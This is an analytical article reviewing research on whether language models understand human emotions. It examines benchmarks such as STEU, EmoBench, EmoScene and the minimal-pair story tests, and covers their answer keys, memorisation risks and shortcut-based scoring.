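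The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. The human figure comes from the studies that originally validated the tests, mostly with students. The following table also shows people's scores from the second part of the research, when they took both the original tests and new versions written by ChatGPT-4. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Basis of the answer key | Six models | People, validation studies | People, new samples | People, ChatGPT's version |
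|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Expert judgement | 78 | 52 | 69 | 93 |
| STEU | Appraisal theory | 78 | 60 | 63 | 62 |
| GEMOK-Blends | Typical signs of each emotion, from theory and research | 85 | 67 | 68 | 47 |
| GECo Regulation | Helpful and harmful coping strategies | 86 | 56 | 54 | 65 |
| GECo Management | Conflict management theory | 75 | 45 | 54 | 49 |
| Average | | 81 | 56 | 62 | 63 |

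The models' lead over people is probably smaller than 25 points. People in the new samples averaged 62% on the original tests, although they took shortened versions of the STEM and STEU. The GECo subtests are also a doubtful comparison because they ask people what they would think or do. Someone who knows that brooding doesn't help may still honestly answer that they would brood. Picking two thoughts at random on the Regulation subtest would earn 50% on average, so people's score of 56% is a poor measure of what they know. The models still had a clear lead on the other three tests, where they averaged about 80% and people averaged about 60%.

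### The questions ChatGPT wrote

After ChatGPT-4 solved the tests, the team told it the answers to the questions it had missed and asked it to write new questions with an answer key. It produced 105 scenarios. A group of 434 people compared them with the originals and found 12% very similar to at least one original. Another 467 people then took one of the original tests and ChatGPT's version of it.

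ChatGPT's version of the STEM was much easier than the original, and its version of the GEMOK-Blends was much harder. The average scores of 62% and 63% are close only because these differences cancel out.

People's scores on the two versions had an average correlation of 0.46, which Schlegel and colleagues call strong. The two versions therefore share about 21% of their variance (0.46 squared), though short tests with rather inconsistent questions can't be expected to correlate much more. The study also contains a different correlation of 0.46, between how often people and models answered each question correctly.

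The study reports no model's score on the new questions, so the 81% comes entirely from existing tests, and we don't know whether the models would score as well on new ones. Testing ChatGPT-4 on its own questions would have been circular, since it also wrote the answer key, but the team could have tested the other models. They would have needed to allow for differences in difficulty, because people scored 69% on the original STEM and 93% on the new one. If a model had scored 78% on the original and 85% on the new one, for example, its smaller gain could mean that memory had helped it on the original.

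Writing the questions is some evidence of knowledge, because ChatGPT-4 produced situations and answers that mostly weren't in the originals. But writing such a question is easier than solving one. The writer can start with relief and describe a situation that typically causes it, which requires only knowing that the two are associated. Some of the new questions also contain obvious cues. In an original STEU question, someone reaches a goal through their own actions, with no further detail, while in one of ChatGPT's scenarios Chris feels "a wave of contentment" as he looks at his artwork.

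### What the team concluded

Schlegel and colleagues conclude that models can give answers "consistent with accurate knowledge about human emotions". They also think ChatGPT-4 has cognitive empathy, in the sense that its answers are consistent with accurate reasoning about emotions. Both claims describe the answers and leave open how the models reached them, and the team lists the models' "black box nature" as a limitation. In their blog post *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, they go further, saying that solving and writing such tests "reflects a high level of conceptual understanding".

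They see the training data mainly as an advantage, because a model that draws on a vast amount of text may make fewer mistakes than a person who relies on their own experience. They add that this text is largely Western and may include false information. They did not check whether the training data included the tests, though complete lists of the STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends questions are online.

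Their results do, however, give weak evidence against memorisation. The GECo Regulation questions are under copyright, and the team could print only summaries of them. If the models succeeded mainly through memory, their lead over people should be smaller on this subtest than on the three tests with public question lists. Their lead was instead largest on GECo Regulation, at 30 points, compared with 26 on the STEM and 18 on each of the other two. The evidence is weak because copyrighted text can also end up in training data and the format of this subtest is easy to exploit.

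### Who decides which answer is right

Test writers can base an answer key on experts, a theory or consensus, meaning the answers people in a reference group tend to give. Consensus keys particularly favour a system that predicts the typical answer.

Suppose a story about a woman's retirement mentions in passing that she had come to dread Mondays. Asked how she feels, 80 of 100 people answer "sad", and the 20 who noticed the detail answer "relieved". If the score for each answer is the share of people who chose it, a system that predicts the most common answer scores 0.8, while those who noticed the detail score 0.2. The average person scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

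The system's lead would be very large over 40 such questions, because hardly anyone agrees with the majority every time. If each person had an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each question, the system would score about 147 on a scale where people average 100 with a standard deviation of 15. Real people's answers aren't independent, so the actual score would be lower, but a system could score well above 100 without noticing anything that most people miss.

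Two early results for GPT-4 used tests with consensus keys. SECEU, introduced in 2023, has 40 scenarios in which the test-taker rates the strength of several emotions. The score is the average distance from the crowd's ratings, which *DialogueLLM* (2023) describes converting to an emotional quotient (EQ) with the formula:

EQ = 100 + 15 × (M − distance) / SD

Here M and SD are the mean and standard deviation of people's distances. A system that always gave the crowd's average rating would have a distance of zero, which no individual is likely to achieve. In *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 had an EQ of 117, higher than 89% of people, and Vicuna, a much weaker open model, had an EQ of 105. The test was new, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, but predicting typical ratings is a good explanation for their scores. According to *Humanizing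 LLMs* (2025), EQ-Bench, a later test with a similar format, uses answers chosen by experts instead of crowd averages.

The Mayer–Salovey–Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) is one of the best-known emotional intelligence tests for people. In *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the Russian version three times, without the sections that use pictures. It scored 117 to 128 for understanding emotions, 103 to 110 for managing them and only 85 to 88 for using them to help thinking.

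Vzorin and colleagues chose the Russian version because GPT-4 was less likely to have been trained on its answers. Memorisation is still possible, since a model might apply what it learned from English text. But in the sections on using emotions, GPT-4 changed its answer to 40% of the questions at least once across the three runs, and one would expect a model that had memorised the answer key to be more consistent.

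The STEU's answer key comes from appraisal theory, which connects relief with the end of something unpleasant, as in Alfonso's case. Because the key doesn't depend on what most people answer, it can be correct when most people are wrong, provided the theory is correct.

But people in the original study agreed with the STEU's answer key only 60% of the time, and some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible. In one question, Quan's wife says something that surprises him. Three of the options could explain his surprise: she talked much more than usual, she raised unusual topics, or her news wasn't what he had expected.

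Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* that there is no single accepted theory of emotion. According to some theories, the same bodily sensations can be anxiety in one context and excitement in another, depending on the concepts people have learned. They argue that, if those theories are right, tests that use short stories without a cultural context may measure the wrong thing.

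A theory-based answer key doesn't rule out learned associations either. A model has probably read many explanations of appraisal theory, and some STEU questions state the appraisals outright. The question about someone who reaches a goal through their own actions is close to a textbook description of pride, so the model doesn't have to work out what the person wanted.

### Knowledge of emotions and inference about people

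Published criticism of the Schlegel study seems to come mostly from people in industry rather than emotion researchers. In Live Science's *New study claims AI 'understands' emotion better than us*, several object that multiple-choice tests are very different from real emotional situations. The security specialist Taimur Ijlal says the result means the models "gave the statistically expected answer more often".

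Ijlal's objection applies even if the answer key isn't based on consensus. In a hypothetical test of ten questions, 60% of people choose the right answer on eight of them. On the other two, 40% choose the right answer and 50% choose the same wrong one. People average 56%, but a system that always gives the most common answer scores 80%. These scores are close to the study's 56% and 81%, so the models could have beaten the average person by that much without understanding anything that most people don't.

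A test of social judgement shows that memorised answers can't fully explain high scores, at least for this related ability. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) deliberately chose a test whose answer key wasn't public. For each of 12 difficult situations at work, test-takers pick the best and worst of four actions, which 109 experts had rated. On a scale from −24 to 24, 276 applicants for pilot training averaged 14.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, and four other chatbots averaged between 13.9 and 17.5.

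In one situation, only 26% of applicants picked the action that the experts thought best, but the chatbots picked it in 90% of their attempts. In another, 59% of applicants picked the best action and no chatbot did. The chatbots evidently had not memorised the answer key and were not simply copying the majority. They seem to have learned something closer to expert advice, which is also common in books and articles about work.

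More recent models have done worse on new questions. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, the 2026 study that compared apparent and hidden emotions, used 480 questions written by experts and based on the same model of emotional intelligence as the MSCEIT. On the questions with a right answer, the best of its nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 57% in English and 64% in Chinese. Of those, on the questions that asked models to predict emotions, no model scored above 57% in either language.

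The comparison does not show that the older models' 81% was due to memorised answers, because the new questions may be harder or have more debatable answers, and different models took the two sets. A better comparison would give the same models and the same people both old and new questions. Nobody seems to have published scores on the five older tests for the leading models of late 2026.

Together, these results are good evidence that models had usable knowledge of emotions by 2024. They did well on tests with several kinds of answer key, including one that they could not have memorised. However the models acquired it, that knowledge is valuable to someone who wants to know how people usually react to a setback or what tends to calm an angry colleague.

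The evidence that the models were inferring what a particular person felt is much weaker. The STEU has no second version of Alfonso's story in which the unpleasant supervisor was the only person protecting his job, and a model can score highly by always choosing the typical reaction.

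## Scenarios written to defeat common associations

A student gets an F in a hard exam from a teacher who thinks F stands for "full" and gives it as the top mark, so the student is proud. A model that answers "disappointment" has followed the usual association with an F instead of the meaning given in the story.

If a test consisted entirely of such exceptions and always included the typical reaction among the options, a program that relied only on typical reactions would score close to zero, which is worse than guessing. The story about the F comes from EmoBench, the 2024 test for which Sabour and colleagues tried to write questions of this kind.

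### How EmoBench works

EmoBench has 400 multiple-choice questions, each in English and Chinese. Sabour and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for scenarios, but the emotions and their causes were explicit in its drafts. They took topics from the drafts and wrote the scenarios by hand.

Half of the questions test emotional understanding. They come from 121 scenarios with one to three people, and each person can be the subject of a separate question because their emotions may differ. The test-taker picks the person's emotion, then its cause, and gets credit only if both are right. In the F story, the emotion options are disappointment, nervousness, pride and sadness. Models tended to choose disappointment, on the grounds that the student had failed.

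The rule about causes makes lucky guesses rare. A sample question in the instructions for human participants has six options for the emotion and six for the cause, so random guessing would get both right once in 36 times (2.8%). A model that picks "pride" only because people are often proud of exam results also has to recognise that the F was a good mark.

The questions on understanding fall into four categories:

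- Complex emotions include reactions that look wrong for the feeling. Jamie, after a day of bad luck, drops his ice cream and laughs hysterically, out of frustration.
- Personal beliefs and experiences cover differences between people. Someone brought up to think lateness rude is embarrassed to arrive late, while a colleague from elsewhere isn't bothered.
- Emotional cues are signs such as a sigh or a red face, which can indicate more than one feeling.
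- Perspective taking covers what a person does and doesn't know. Someone who criticises a painting without knowing that their brother painted it has no reason to feel embarrassed. The F story also belongs here, as a "strange story" with an invented rule.

The other 200 questions test emotional application. The test-taker chooses the most effective thing to do or say in a dilemma, such as being asked for money by a relative when short of it. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that these questions still tend to contain common patterns, so they have less bearing on the complaint about emotion benchmarks.

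### What GPT-4's score showed

GPT-4 scored highest of the models in the 2024 paper, with 59.75% on the English questions about understanding and 54.12% on the Chinese ones. Choosing at random would score 2.62%, and always choosing the most frequent option would score 11.5%. GPT-3.5 scored 33% in English, and the smallest Llama 2 model scored 12%, about the same as always choosing the most frequent option. Asking the models to reason in writing first generally helped little or not at all.

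GPT-4 scored about 75% on emotional application, compared with 37% for always choosing the most frequent option. Its lower score on emotional understanding doesn't necessarily mean that it was worse at understanding, because that task requires identifying both the emotion and its cause. A model that identifies each 77% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will get both right only about 60% of the time.

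Sabour and colleagues concluded that language models still rely on frequent patterns, and answers like "disappointment" for the F story support this. But if the questions work as intended, a program that used only common associations should get almost none right, and GPT-4 got well over half. Even on perspective taking, its weakest category, it scored 50% in English, compared with about 3% for random choice. I think this shows that the best model of the time could often set a common association aside, but also often failed to.

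Both readings assume that the questions defeat common associations, but the two baselines can't confirm this because they ignore the stories. A better baseline would answer each question with people's usual reaction to the event. One could build it by showing people only the event ("a student gets an F"), collecting their answers and scoring those against the key. If this baseline scored 5%, GPT-4's 60% would be impressive, but a score of 40% would mean that the usual reaction is the correct answer to many of the questions.

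### The human comparison

People did better than every model on both parts of EmoBench, although GPT-4 came close to their average, particularly on emotional application. Sabour and colleagues recruited 48 people with an average age of about 23 and split them into four groups of 12, one for each combination of language and part. Each person answered 30 questions.

To take part, people had to answer six other EmoBench questions without a mistake. Someone who gets 70% of such questions right would pass about 12% of the time (0.7⁶), so a filter like this removes most people of middling ability. The "average human" in the comparison is therefore the average of young adults who had already answered a sample of the test perfectly. However, 48 of the 70 people who registered got in, so either most of them found the questions easy or the six screening questions were easier than the rest.

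Thirty questions is also a small sample. A model with a true accuracy of 60% could easily score anywhere from 42% to 78% on a random set of that size. Giving people and models the same questions makes the comparison fairer, but a different set of 30 might have changed the gap between them by several points.

### Newer models on the same questions

*MICA* (2026), a paper about training models for emotional support conversations, reports scores for models from 2025. Scores for the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find. The table also includes GPT-4's English scores from the original paper.

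| Model | Understanding (%) | Application (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, in the 2024 paper | 60 | 76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 74 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43 | 70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 | 67 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of 2025, scored only 2 points higher than GPT-4 on understanding and slightly lower on application. The comparison is rough, because the two teams may have used different prompts or languages. Still, models improved so much on other tests in those years that the lack of progress here needs explaining.

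Models may still fall for the same associations, or many of the remaining "mistakes" may be disagreements with a debatable answer key, which better reasoning wouldn't remove. The application scores point towards the second explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by only 7 points. The gap on understanding is 31 points, so those questions do separate strong models from weak ones, though it is unclear what keeps the strong ones near 60%.

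### Answers that people could dispute

In another EmoBench question, the narrator has acrophobia, a fear of heights. The lift is out of order, so the narrator has to take the stairs to an office on the top floor of a tall building and considers it "a nice little exercise". The options are excitement, fear, disapproval and nervousness. Models tended to answer "fear", but the answer key lists "excitement".

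Sabour and colleagues count this as faulty reasoning, because having a phobia doesn't always lead to fear. They are right that the narrator doesn't sound afraid, and a staircase inside a building may offer no view of the drop. But some people with acrophobia find stairwells frightening, and few people are excited by climbing to the top of a tall building. Test takers have to reach "excitement" by elimination, because the obvious answer, mild contentment, isn't on the list. A model that answers "fear" may have simply associated the phobia with fear, or it may have reasoned about stairwells and reached a different conclusion from the test writers. We can't tell which from the wrong answer alone. The F story is a much better item because it states the teacher's rule, which leaves little room for disappointment.

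The application questions have similar problems. In one, Peter's best friend jokes that Peter is the reason their group keeps losing at video games. Models favoured an apology and a promise to improve, whereas the test writers preferred gentle humour. Gentle humour is probably good advice in many friendships, but the best response depends on the friend.

To check the answer key for the application questions, four people divided a point among the options for each question according to preference, and their agreement was very high (kappa = 0.85). For the understanding questions, each scenario's writer also wrote its answer, which others reviewed. All of these people were authors on the paper. A reviewer who already knows the intended twist will find it more convincing than an outsider would, so these reviews are weaker evidence than independent answers from outsiders. The emotion categories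 can also be odd. The instructions follow a theory that builds complex emotions out of basic ones and define pride as joy plus anger, but most students who are proud of a top mark don't feel angry about it.

Debatable answer keys lower the score a perfect reasoner could reach. If a fifth of the questions were like the staircase question and careful readers split evenly on them, a perfect reasoner would score about 90%. Publishing how outsiders answered each question would let testers exclude the disputed ones.

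### Training models on similar questions

If EmoBench requires reasoning, teaching models to reason about emotions might raise their scores. Sreedar, Pillay and Patade (2026), in *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning*, tried this with four small open models. They had a language model play both client and therapist in invented therapy sessions, then turn the sessions into about 3,000 multiple-choice questions with written explanations. The questions had the same two parts and categories as EmoBench. The researchers fine-tuned the four models on the questions and explanations, then tested them on EmoBench.

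| Model | Understanding, before | Understanding, after | Application, before | Application, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.5 | 15.5 | 40.5 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.0 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.0 | 29.0 | 68.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 19.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 | 56.5 |

These percentages come from the detailed results. The paper's abstract gives different figures for Mistral after training, 20.5 for understanding and 60.0 for application.

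Two models improved a lot and two hardly changed. Llama started at 13% on the application questions, about half the 24% expected from random choice, so it must often have given no usable answer. The models had to reply in JSON, a fixed format, and Sreedar and colleagues report that training made them follow it more reliably.

Suppose training taught Llama only how to give a usable reply. Its score of 13.0 before training would then be its score after training, 60.5, multiplied by the share of its earlier replies that were usable, so that share would be 21%. The understanding scores give nearly the same share, 19% (4.0 / 21.5). For Mistral the two shares are 65% and 68%. So for each model, a single rate of unusable replies would account for both gains. This isn't proof, since Llama's 4.0% is only eight correct answers, but it is what we would expect if the format was most of the problem. A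 format problem would also explain why Qwen and Gemma, which started well above chance, gained almost nothing.

A control experiment could settle the matter by training the same models on 3,000 questions in the same format but on another subject, for example geography. If their EmoBench scores rose just as much, the explanations about emotions would have contributed little.

*MICA* describes training that was very different from EmoBench. The models practised long support conversations with a simulated user, and after each reply a second model judged whether the user's emotional needs were closer to being met. Qwen3-8B's score on a test of such conversations rose from 13 to 42. Its EmoBench scores rose from 31% to 38% for understanding and from 67% to 68% for application. Practice with multiple-choice questions can't explain the gain in understanding, so that gain is somewhat better evidence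 that the model learned something general about people. But the larger Qwen3-32B gained only 3 points in understanding.

### EmoScene and the statistics of its answer key

EmoBench has few questions because people had to write them. For EmoScene (2026), Kotaprolu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 4,731 scenarios. They gave the model events from a database that links events to feelings, bodily symptoms and facial expressions, and told it to convey the emotion without naming it. Three English instructors then decided whether the main character felt each of eight emotions, and the majority answer was treated as correct.

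Some EmoScene scenarios include cues that suggest the wrong emotion. In one, Pamela comes across an old photo of herself with Jason. Her heart skips a beat and her palms become clammy, but she chuckles and sends him the picture. The answer key lists joy, surprise and trust, while a model that reacted only to her palms might answer fear. But GPT-4o builds the scenarios from a database of common associations, so they will usually follow those associations. EmoScene therefore removes emotion words more consistently than it defeats associations.

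Kotaprolu and colleagues tested seven open models from 2024, which got all eight labels right for only about 10% to 25% of the scenarios. The annotators often disagreed too, with an average kappa of 0.43, and 0.27 for trust, the most common label. In one scenario, Keisha soothes a crying baby and offers to hold it while the flustered mother collects herself. The answer key lists Keisha's emotion as trust. Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, described Keisha as caring but found no sign that she trusted anyone, which seems to me a fair use of the word. Kotaprolu and colleagues reply that a warm gesture like this counts as a sign of trust in the theory behind their labels. If so, the model misunderstood how the theory uses the word, not what Keisha felt.

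The team also tried to improve the models' answers afterwards, using statistics on which emotions occur together. A model's probabilities for the eight emotions go into a formula that scores every possible combination of labels, and the combination with the highest score becomes the answer:

score = Σ Eᵢ log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) + α (Σ θᵢ Eᵢ + Σ θᵢⱼ Eᵢ Eⱼ)

Here Eᵢ is 1 if the combination includes emotion i and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the model's probability that the character feels it. The number θᵢ is low for emotions that are rare in the answer key. The number θᵢⱼ is positive for pairs that occur together more often than chance, such as anger and disgust, and negative for pairs such as joy and sadness. The setting α controls how much these statistics count.

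Suppose a model gives anger a probability of 60%, and anger appears in 10% of scenarios. The model's term is log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, and θ for anger is log(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.20. With α = 0.5, the total is 0.41 − 1.10 = −0.69, so the formula drops anger unless its pairings with other emotions make up the difference. It would do the same for any scenario in which the model gave those probabilities.

In one test item, Sonia looks at Frank's photos from Bali, and her stomach feels unsettled. The model answered anger, anticipation and sadness. The formula removed anger, leaving anticipation and sadness, which matched the answer key. It did this without using any more information about Sonia.

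When the models reasoned in writing first, the correction raised the share of correct yes-or-no decisions across the seven models from 79.9% to 82.1%. Most of the gain came from two models that had said "yes" too often, Gemma-2-2B (up 7.9 points) and Qwen2.5-7B (up 6.3). Four of the other five gained about 0.1 points or less. For Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, about two-thirds of the improvement in macro-F1 came from how common each emotion is, and the rest from the pairs.

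The statistics came from all the benchmark labels, including those for the scenarios on which the team scored the models. The team also chose the α that worked best for each model on those scenarios. Researchers normally tune and test a method on separate data, because otherwise it can fit the answers it is supposed to predict. The effect here is probably small, because 36 statistics that summarise nearly 38,000 labels can't store individual answers. Half of the scenarios would also have given similar statistics.

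The correction raised scores by using knowledge about the answer key rather than about the people in the stories, which suggests a more serious problem with the test. Using base rates isn't cheating in itself, and a good reasoner would also use the fact that joy and sadness seldom go together. But trust appears in 48% of EmoScene's scenarios because of how GPT-4o wrote them and how three people labelled them, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people feel trust.

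A test meant to require reasoning therefore needs a baseline that uses only the label statistics, not the text. On EmoScene, the average scenario has 1.77 of the eight emotions, and no emotion appears in more than half of the scenarios. Always answering "no" would get 78% of the decisions right, and several models did worse. Gemma-2-2B, after its correction, beat this baseline by less than a point. The share of scenarios where a model gets all eight labels right is a better measure, because always answering "no" achieves this for only 8% of them.

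### Whether exceptions become patterns

Once researchers publish a test built from exceptions, developers can train models on it, and the models can learn the exceptions as they would any other pattern. Sabour and colleagues released their questions in 2024, so newer models may have memorised some of the answers.

A model could also learn how such tests work without having seen the questions. In the F story and the staircase story, as Sabour and colleagues print them, the correct emotion is the only pleasant one of the four options. A model that had learned to choose the cheerful option when a story sounds like bad news but contains a twist would get both emotions right without understanding grades or phobias. It would still have to choose the cause, but the option that mentions the twist would be a good guess. Mixing in ordinary stories helps because a model that always answers as if there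 were a twist loses marks on them.

The usual reply is that people can write new exceptions faster than old ones stop being useful, and people do keep writing them. Testers can also keep some questions private. Parks and colleagues cite preventing "gaming" as a reason not to publish all the data.

*Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026) presents 1,000 scenes in which one event makes one person feel good and another feel bad. In one scene, a wedge jams a bedroom door. The daughter inside is relieved because she knows the door will stay shut, while her mother in the hallway is afraid because she thinks someone is forcing it. A program that links each event to one emotion can't label both people correctly. The best of seven language models, GPT-5.5, reached a macro-F1 of 67%, and four older emotion classifiers scored close to chance. Two annotators who labelled the scenes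 independently chose the same emotion about 86% of the time.

Newly written scenes can still be answered from common associations. In another of these scenes, one woman wins a raffle and the runner-up argues with the staff. The answer key is joy and anger, which can be guessed from the stock situation. Some of GPT-5.5's errors also seem to come from using different definitions. Its precision and recall imply that it chose "relief" for about 500 of the 1,000 people with a positive emotion, whereas the key has 221, and it often missed joy and gratitude. Bommana and colleagues built the scenes to fixed rules, under which relief requires a threat that has passed and gratitude requires someone who helped. A model that doesn't know those rules can recognize that a person is pleased and still choose the wrong word.

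In the same paper that introduced these scenes, Bommana and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on a mixture of the scenes and GoEmotions comments. The model did better than when trained on either source alone, both on their own test and on six of ten other emotion datasets. The objection that tests quickly become training data is therefore right, but the improvement on other datasets suggests that the classifier learned something broader than the scenes themselves.

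How much the objection matters depends on how broad the new pattern is. A model that learned from the F story only that an F can be a good mark would be no better prepared for a story about a choir that gives black ribbons to its best singers. If it had instead learned that people judge a result by what it means under the rules they know, it would also get the choir story right, and it would be odd to call that a shortcut. New questions can distinguish these two kinds of learning only if they vary the kind of exception, not just the names and the setting.

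## Controlled changes to goals, beliefs and outcomes

A model that answers "pride" to the story about the F may have used the teacher's odd rule, or it may pick the cheerful option whenever a story contains a twist. A second version of the story, in which the teacher uses F in the ordinary way and nothing else changes, can separate these explanations. The student should now be disappointed, so a model that always picks the cheerful option gets it wrong. The two versions form a minimal pair, meaning two items that differ in one fact. The test writer chooses that fact so that the right answer should either change or stay the same.

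A test that doesn't pair stories with different right answers can reward a model for always giving the same answer. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used stories in which someone makes a tactless remark without realising it, such as one where Lisa tells Jill that her curtains are horrible just after Jill has bought them. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer to every question of this kind is no. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, outscored people, with perfect marks in all but one of its runs. Follow-up tests that varied how likely the speaker was to know showed that this lead was illusory, and the model may have tended to answer that people don't know things. GPT-4 did badly for a different reason. It identified that Jill would be hurt, but usually replied that the story didn't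 say what Lisa knew. When the team asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered every question correctly.

Pairs are most informative if a model gets credit only for answering both versions correctly. When the answer should change between versions, a model that always gives the same answer gets at most half of the items right and none of the pairs. A model that guesses among four options gets 25% of the items right on average, but only about 6% of the pairs. A benchmark also needs pairs where the answer should stay the same, such as two stories about a rejected applicant that differ only in whether the interview was on a Tuesday or a Thursday.

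Testing a model on two versions of a story that differ in one fact also makes its mistakes easier to interpret. A model can fail a single hard story because of an unusual word, a confusing plot or a debatable answer key, but the two versions share most of these difficulties. If the model gets only one version right, the changed fact is the first thing to suspect.

### One pair, step by step

Gandhi and colleagues produce such items in bulk from a causal template, a list of facts that together determine an emotion. A language model fills in the wording. For the story of Amy and the two colleges, the template has five parts:

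1. The background is that Amy is at high school and applying to college.
2. Her goal is either the local state college or a private one.
3. Her perceived control is either high, because she thinks she can influence the decision, or low, because she thinks it is mostly random.
4. The outcome is that one college accepts her and the other rejects her.
5. The emotion follows from the rest. According to appraisal theory, Amy is joyful if she gets what she wanted and felt in control, and grateful if she gets it without feeling in control. If she doesn't get it, she is frustrated if she felt in control and disappointed if she didn't.

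Suppose Amy thinks admissions decisions are mostly random, and the private college accepts her while the state college rejects her. If she wanted the state college, she is disappointed. Changing only the sentence about her goal, so that she wanted the private college, makes her grateful.

Two goals, two levels of control and two outcomes give eight versions of the story. Each outcome occurs in four versions, and the theory predicts a different one of the four emotions for each, so a program that looked only at the outcome would match the theory 25% of the time, the same as guessing. Counting hopeful and gloomy words wouldn't help either, because every version contains both an acceptance and a rejection.

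Each of the eight versions of a story has four questions, about the goal, the control, the outcome and the emotion, which makes 32 per story. Gandhi and colleagues used 20 background stories, ten about goals and control and ten about whether an outcome was safe and whether the person expected it. This gives 640 text questions, and another 640 add a picture of the person's face, for a total of 1,280.

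### Three large models compared with people

Gandhi and colleagues first posted their study in 2024 and later revised it. They collected answers from 567 people, about 20 per question, and treated the most common answer as correct. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models at the time. For comparison, they calculated how often one person's answer matched the majority of the others.

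The table gives the main results for the text questions, as percentages. Guessing would score 25% on emotions and 50% on everything else.

| Fact to infer | Stories about | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Goal and control | 64.0 | Claude 62.3 |
| Outcome | Goal and control | 91.7 | Claude 87.0, GPT-4 80.9 |
| Goal | Goal and control | 86.1 | GPT-4 88.6 |
| Control | Goal and control | 72.8 | Claude 86.8 |
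| Outcome | Safety and expectation | 76.1 | GPT-4 90.4, Claude 89.2 |
| Safety | Safety and expectation | 70.3 | Claude 60.9 |

Claude matched the majority about as well as a typical person when inferring emotions. It was clearly better than people at inferring perceived control, but clearly worse at inferring whether someone felt safe, where it scored only 11 points above guessing. GPT-4 scored 88.6% on goals when prompted to reason in writing first, which generally helped. The table doesn't follow one model throughout because Gandhi and colleagues single out different models for different inferences.

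The answer key is a consensus, so a model that always gave the most common answer would score 100%, while the average person scores 64% on emotions. Claude scored 62.3%, missing the most common answer on more than a third of the questions.

In the goal-and-control stories, Claude's largest lead over people was in inferring control, which needs the least reasoning. In the template, joyful and frustrated characters always felt in control, while grateful and disappointed ones never did. A model can therefore infer control from the emotion word alone if it has learned to associate gratitude with things one can't influence. Inferring goals is harder, because knowing that Amy is joyful doesn't reveal her goal unless the model also knows which college accepted her. GPT-4's score on goals is thus better evidence that a model combined facts about a person, even though its lead over people was small.

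Adding pictures of faces raised agreement on emotions by about 9 points, but Claude's score for inferring outcomes in the goal-and-control stories fell from 87% to 73%. A model that weighs all the evidence properly shouldn't lose accuracy when it gets more of it, though misreading the pictures could also explain the drop.

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the models "seem to have acquired a conceptual understanding" of human emotions and can reason about them. The results on goals and outcomes support a limited version of that claim, that these models could combine what someone wanted with what happened when a short story stated both. The averages don't show how often a model got both items in a pair right. A model that answered 62% of the items correctly would get both right only 38% of the time if its mistakes were unrelated.

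### Four models compared with a theory

Yeo and Jaidka came to a less favourable conclusion in 2025, using stories based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a version based on the game show *Golden Balls*, John and Bill promise each other to split $10,000, and then each secretly chooses to split or steal. Two other versions set the same choice in a business deal and in a couple's decision about whether to commit.

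Each setting has four outcomes, depending on who keeps the promise. The story may also include John's view of whether the outcome is fair or unfair, and whether he holds himself, Bill or both of them responsible. It can include either, both or neither of these details. This gives 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 stories per setting and 144 across the three settings, or 432 with three wordings of each.

The models chose one of six emotions, and the correct answers were based on appraisal theory. Gemma 7B scored 57.9%, OpenAI's o3-mini 55.6%, Mistral 7B 54.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 52.0%, compared with about 17% for guessing. The gap of about 2 points between Gemma and o3-mini could easily be chance, because the test used 432 stories and most were rewordings of one another. Yeo and Jaidka suggest that o3-mini trailed because OpenAI had optimised it for science and mathematics.

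The models also rated how strongly the character felt each emotion. Anger ratings tended to be highest for a character who kept the promise while the other person broke it. Models such as Gemma were exceptions and gave high anger ratings whenever the character thought the outcome was unfair.

That is only partly a fault, because anger is a sensible prediction if John believes he has been treated unfairly, even if nobody cheated him. Predicting anger is more clearly a mistake in stories where John steals, Bill splits and John thinks the outcome is unfair. He presumably means it was unfair to Bill, so regret, one of the six options, fits better than anger.

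The theory predicts that a betrayed player will be angriest if he holds the other player responsible, but stating this had less effect on the anger ratings than expected. This may be a failure to use a relevant fact, but the statement adds little when Bill has just stolen the money after promising to split it, since a reader would already assume that John blames him.

Yeo and Jaidka used 150 backward prompts, which gave the models only a player's emotion and asked what had happened. The models mostly answered that an angry, disappointed or regretful player had been betrayed. They rarely chose the outcome where both players break the promise, although it also leaves the player with nothing. Yeo and Jaidka see this as confusion between similar emotions. However, their theoretical predictions allow all three emotions after a betrayal, and only disappointment when both players break the promise,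 so a model that answered "betrayed" for all three would fit these predictions. The models' trouble linking emotions to responsibility is better evidence of a weakness. Llama's ratings of who was responsible didn't differ reliably between emotions.

Yeo and Jaidka conclude that the models can reason to some extent but rely mainly on heuristics and pattern matching.

### Why the two studies disagree

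The most important difference is the answer key. Gandhi and colleagues also had labels from appraisal theory. In the stories about safety and expectation, these labels matched the majority's choice of emotion only 41% of the time, while people matched one another 69% of the time. Someone who always gave the most popular answer would therefore have scored 41% against the theory's labels, and might have seemed poor at reasoning about emotions.

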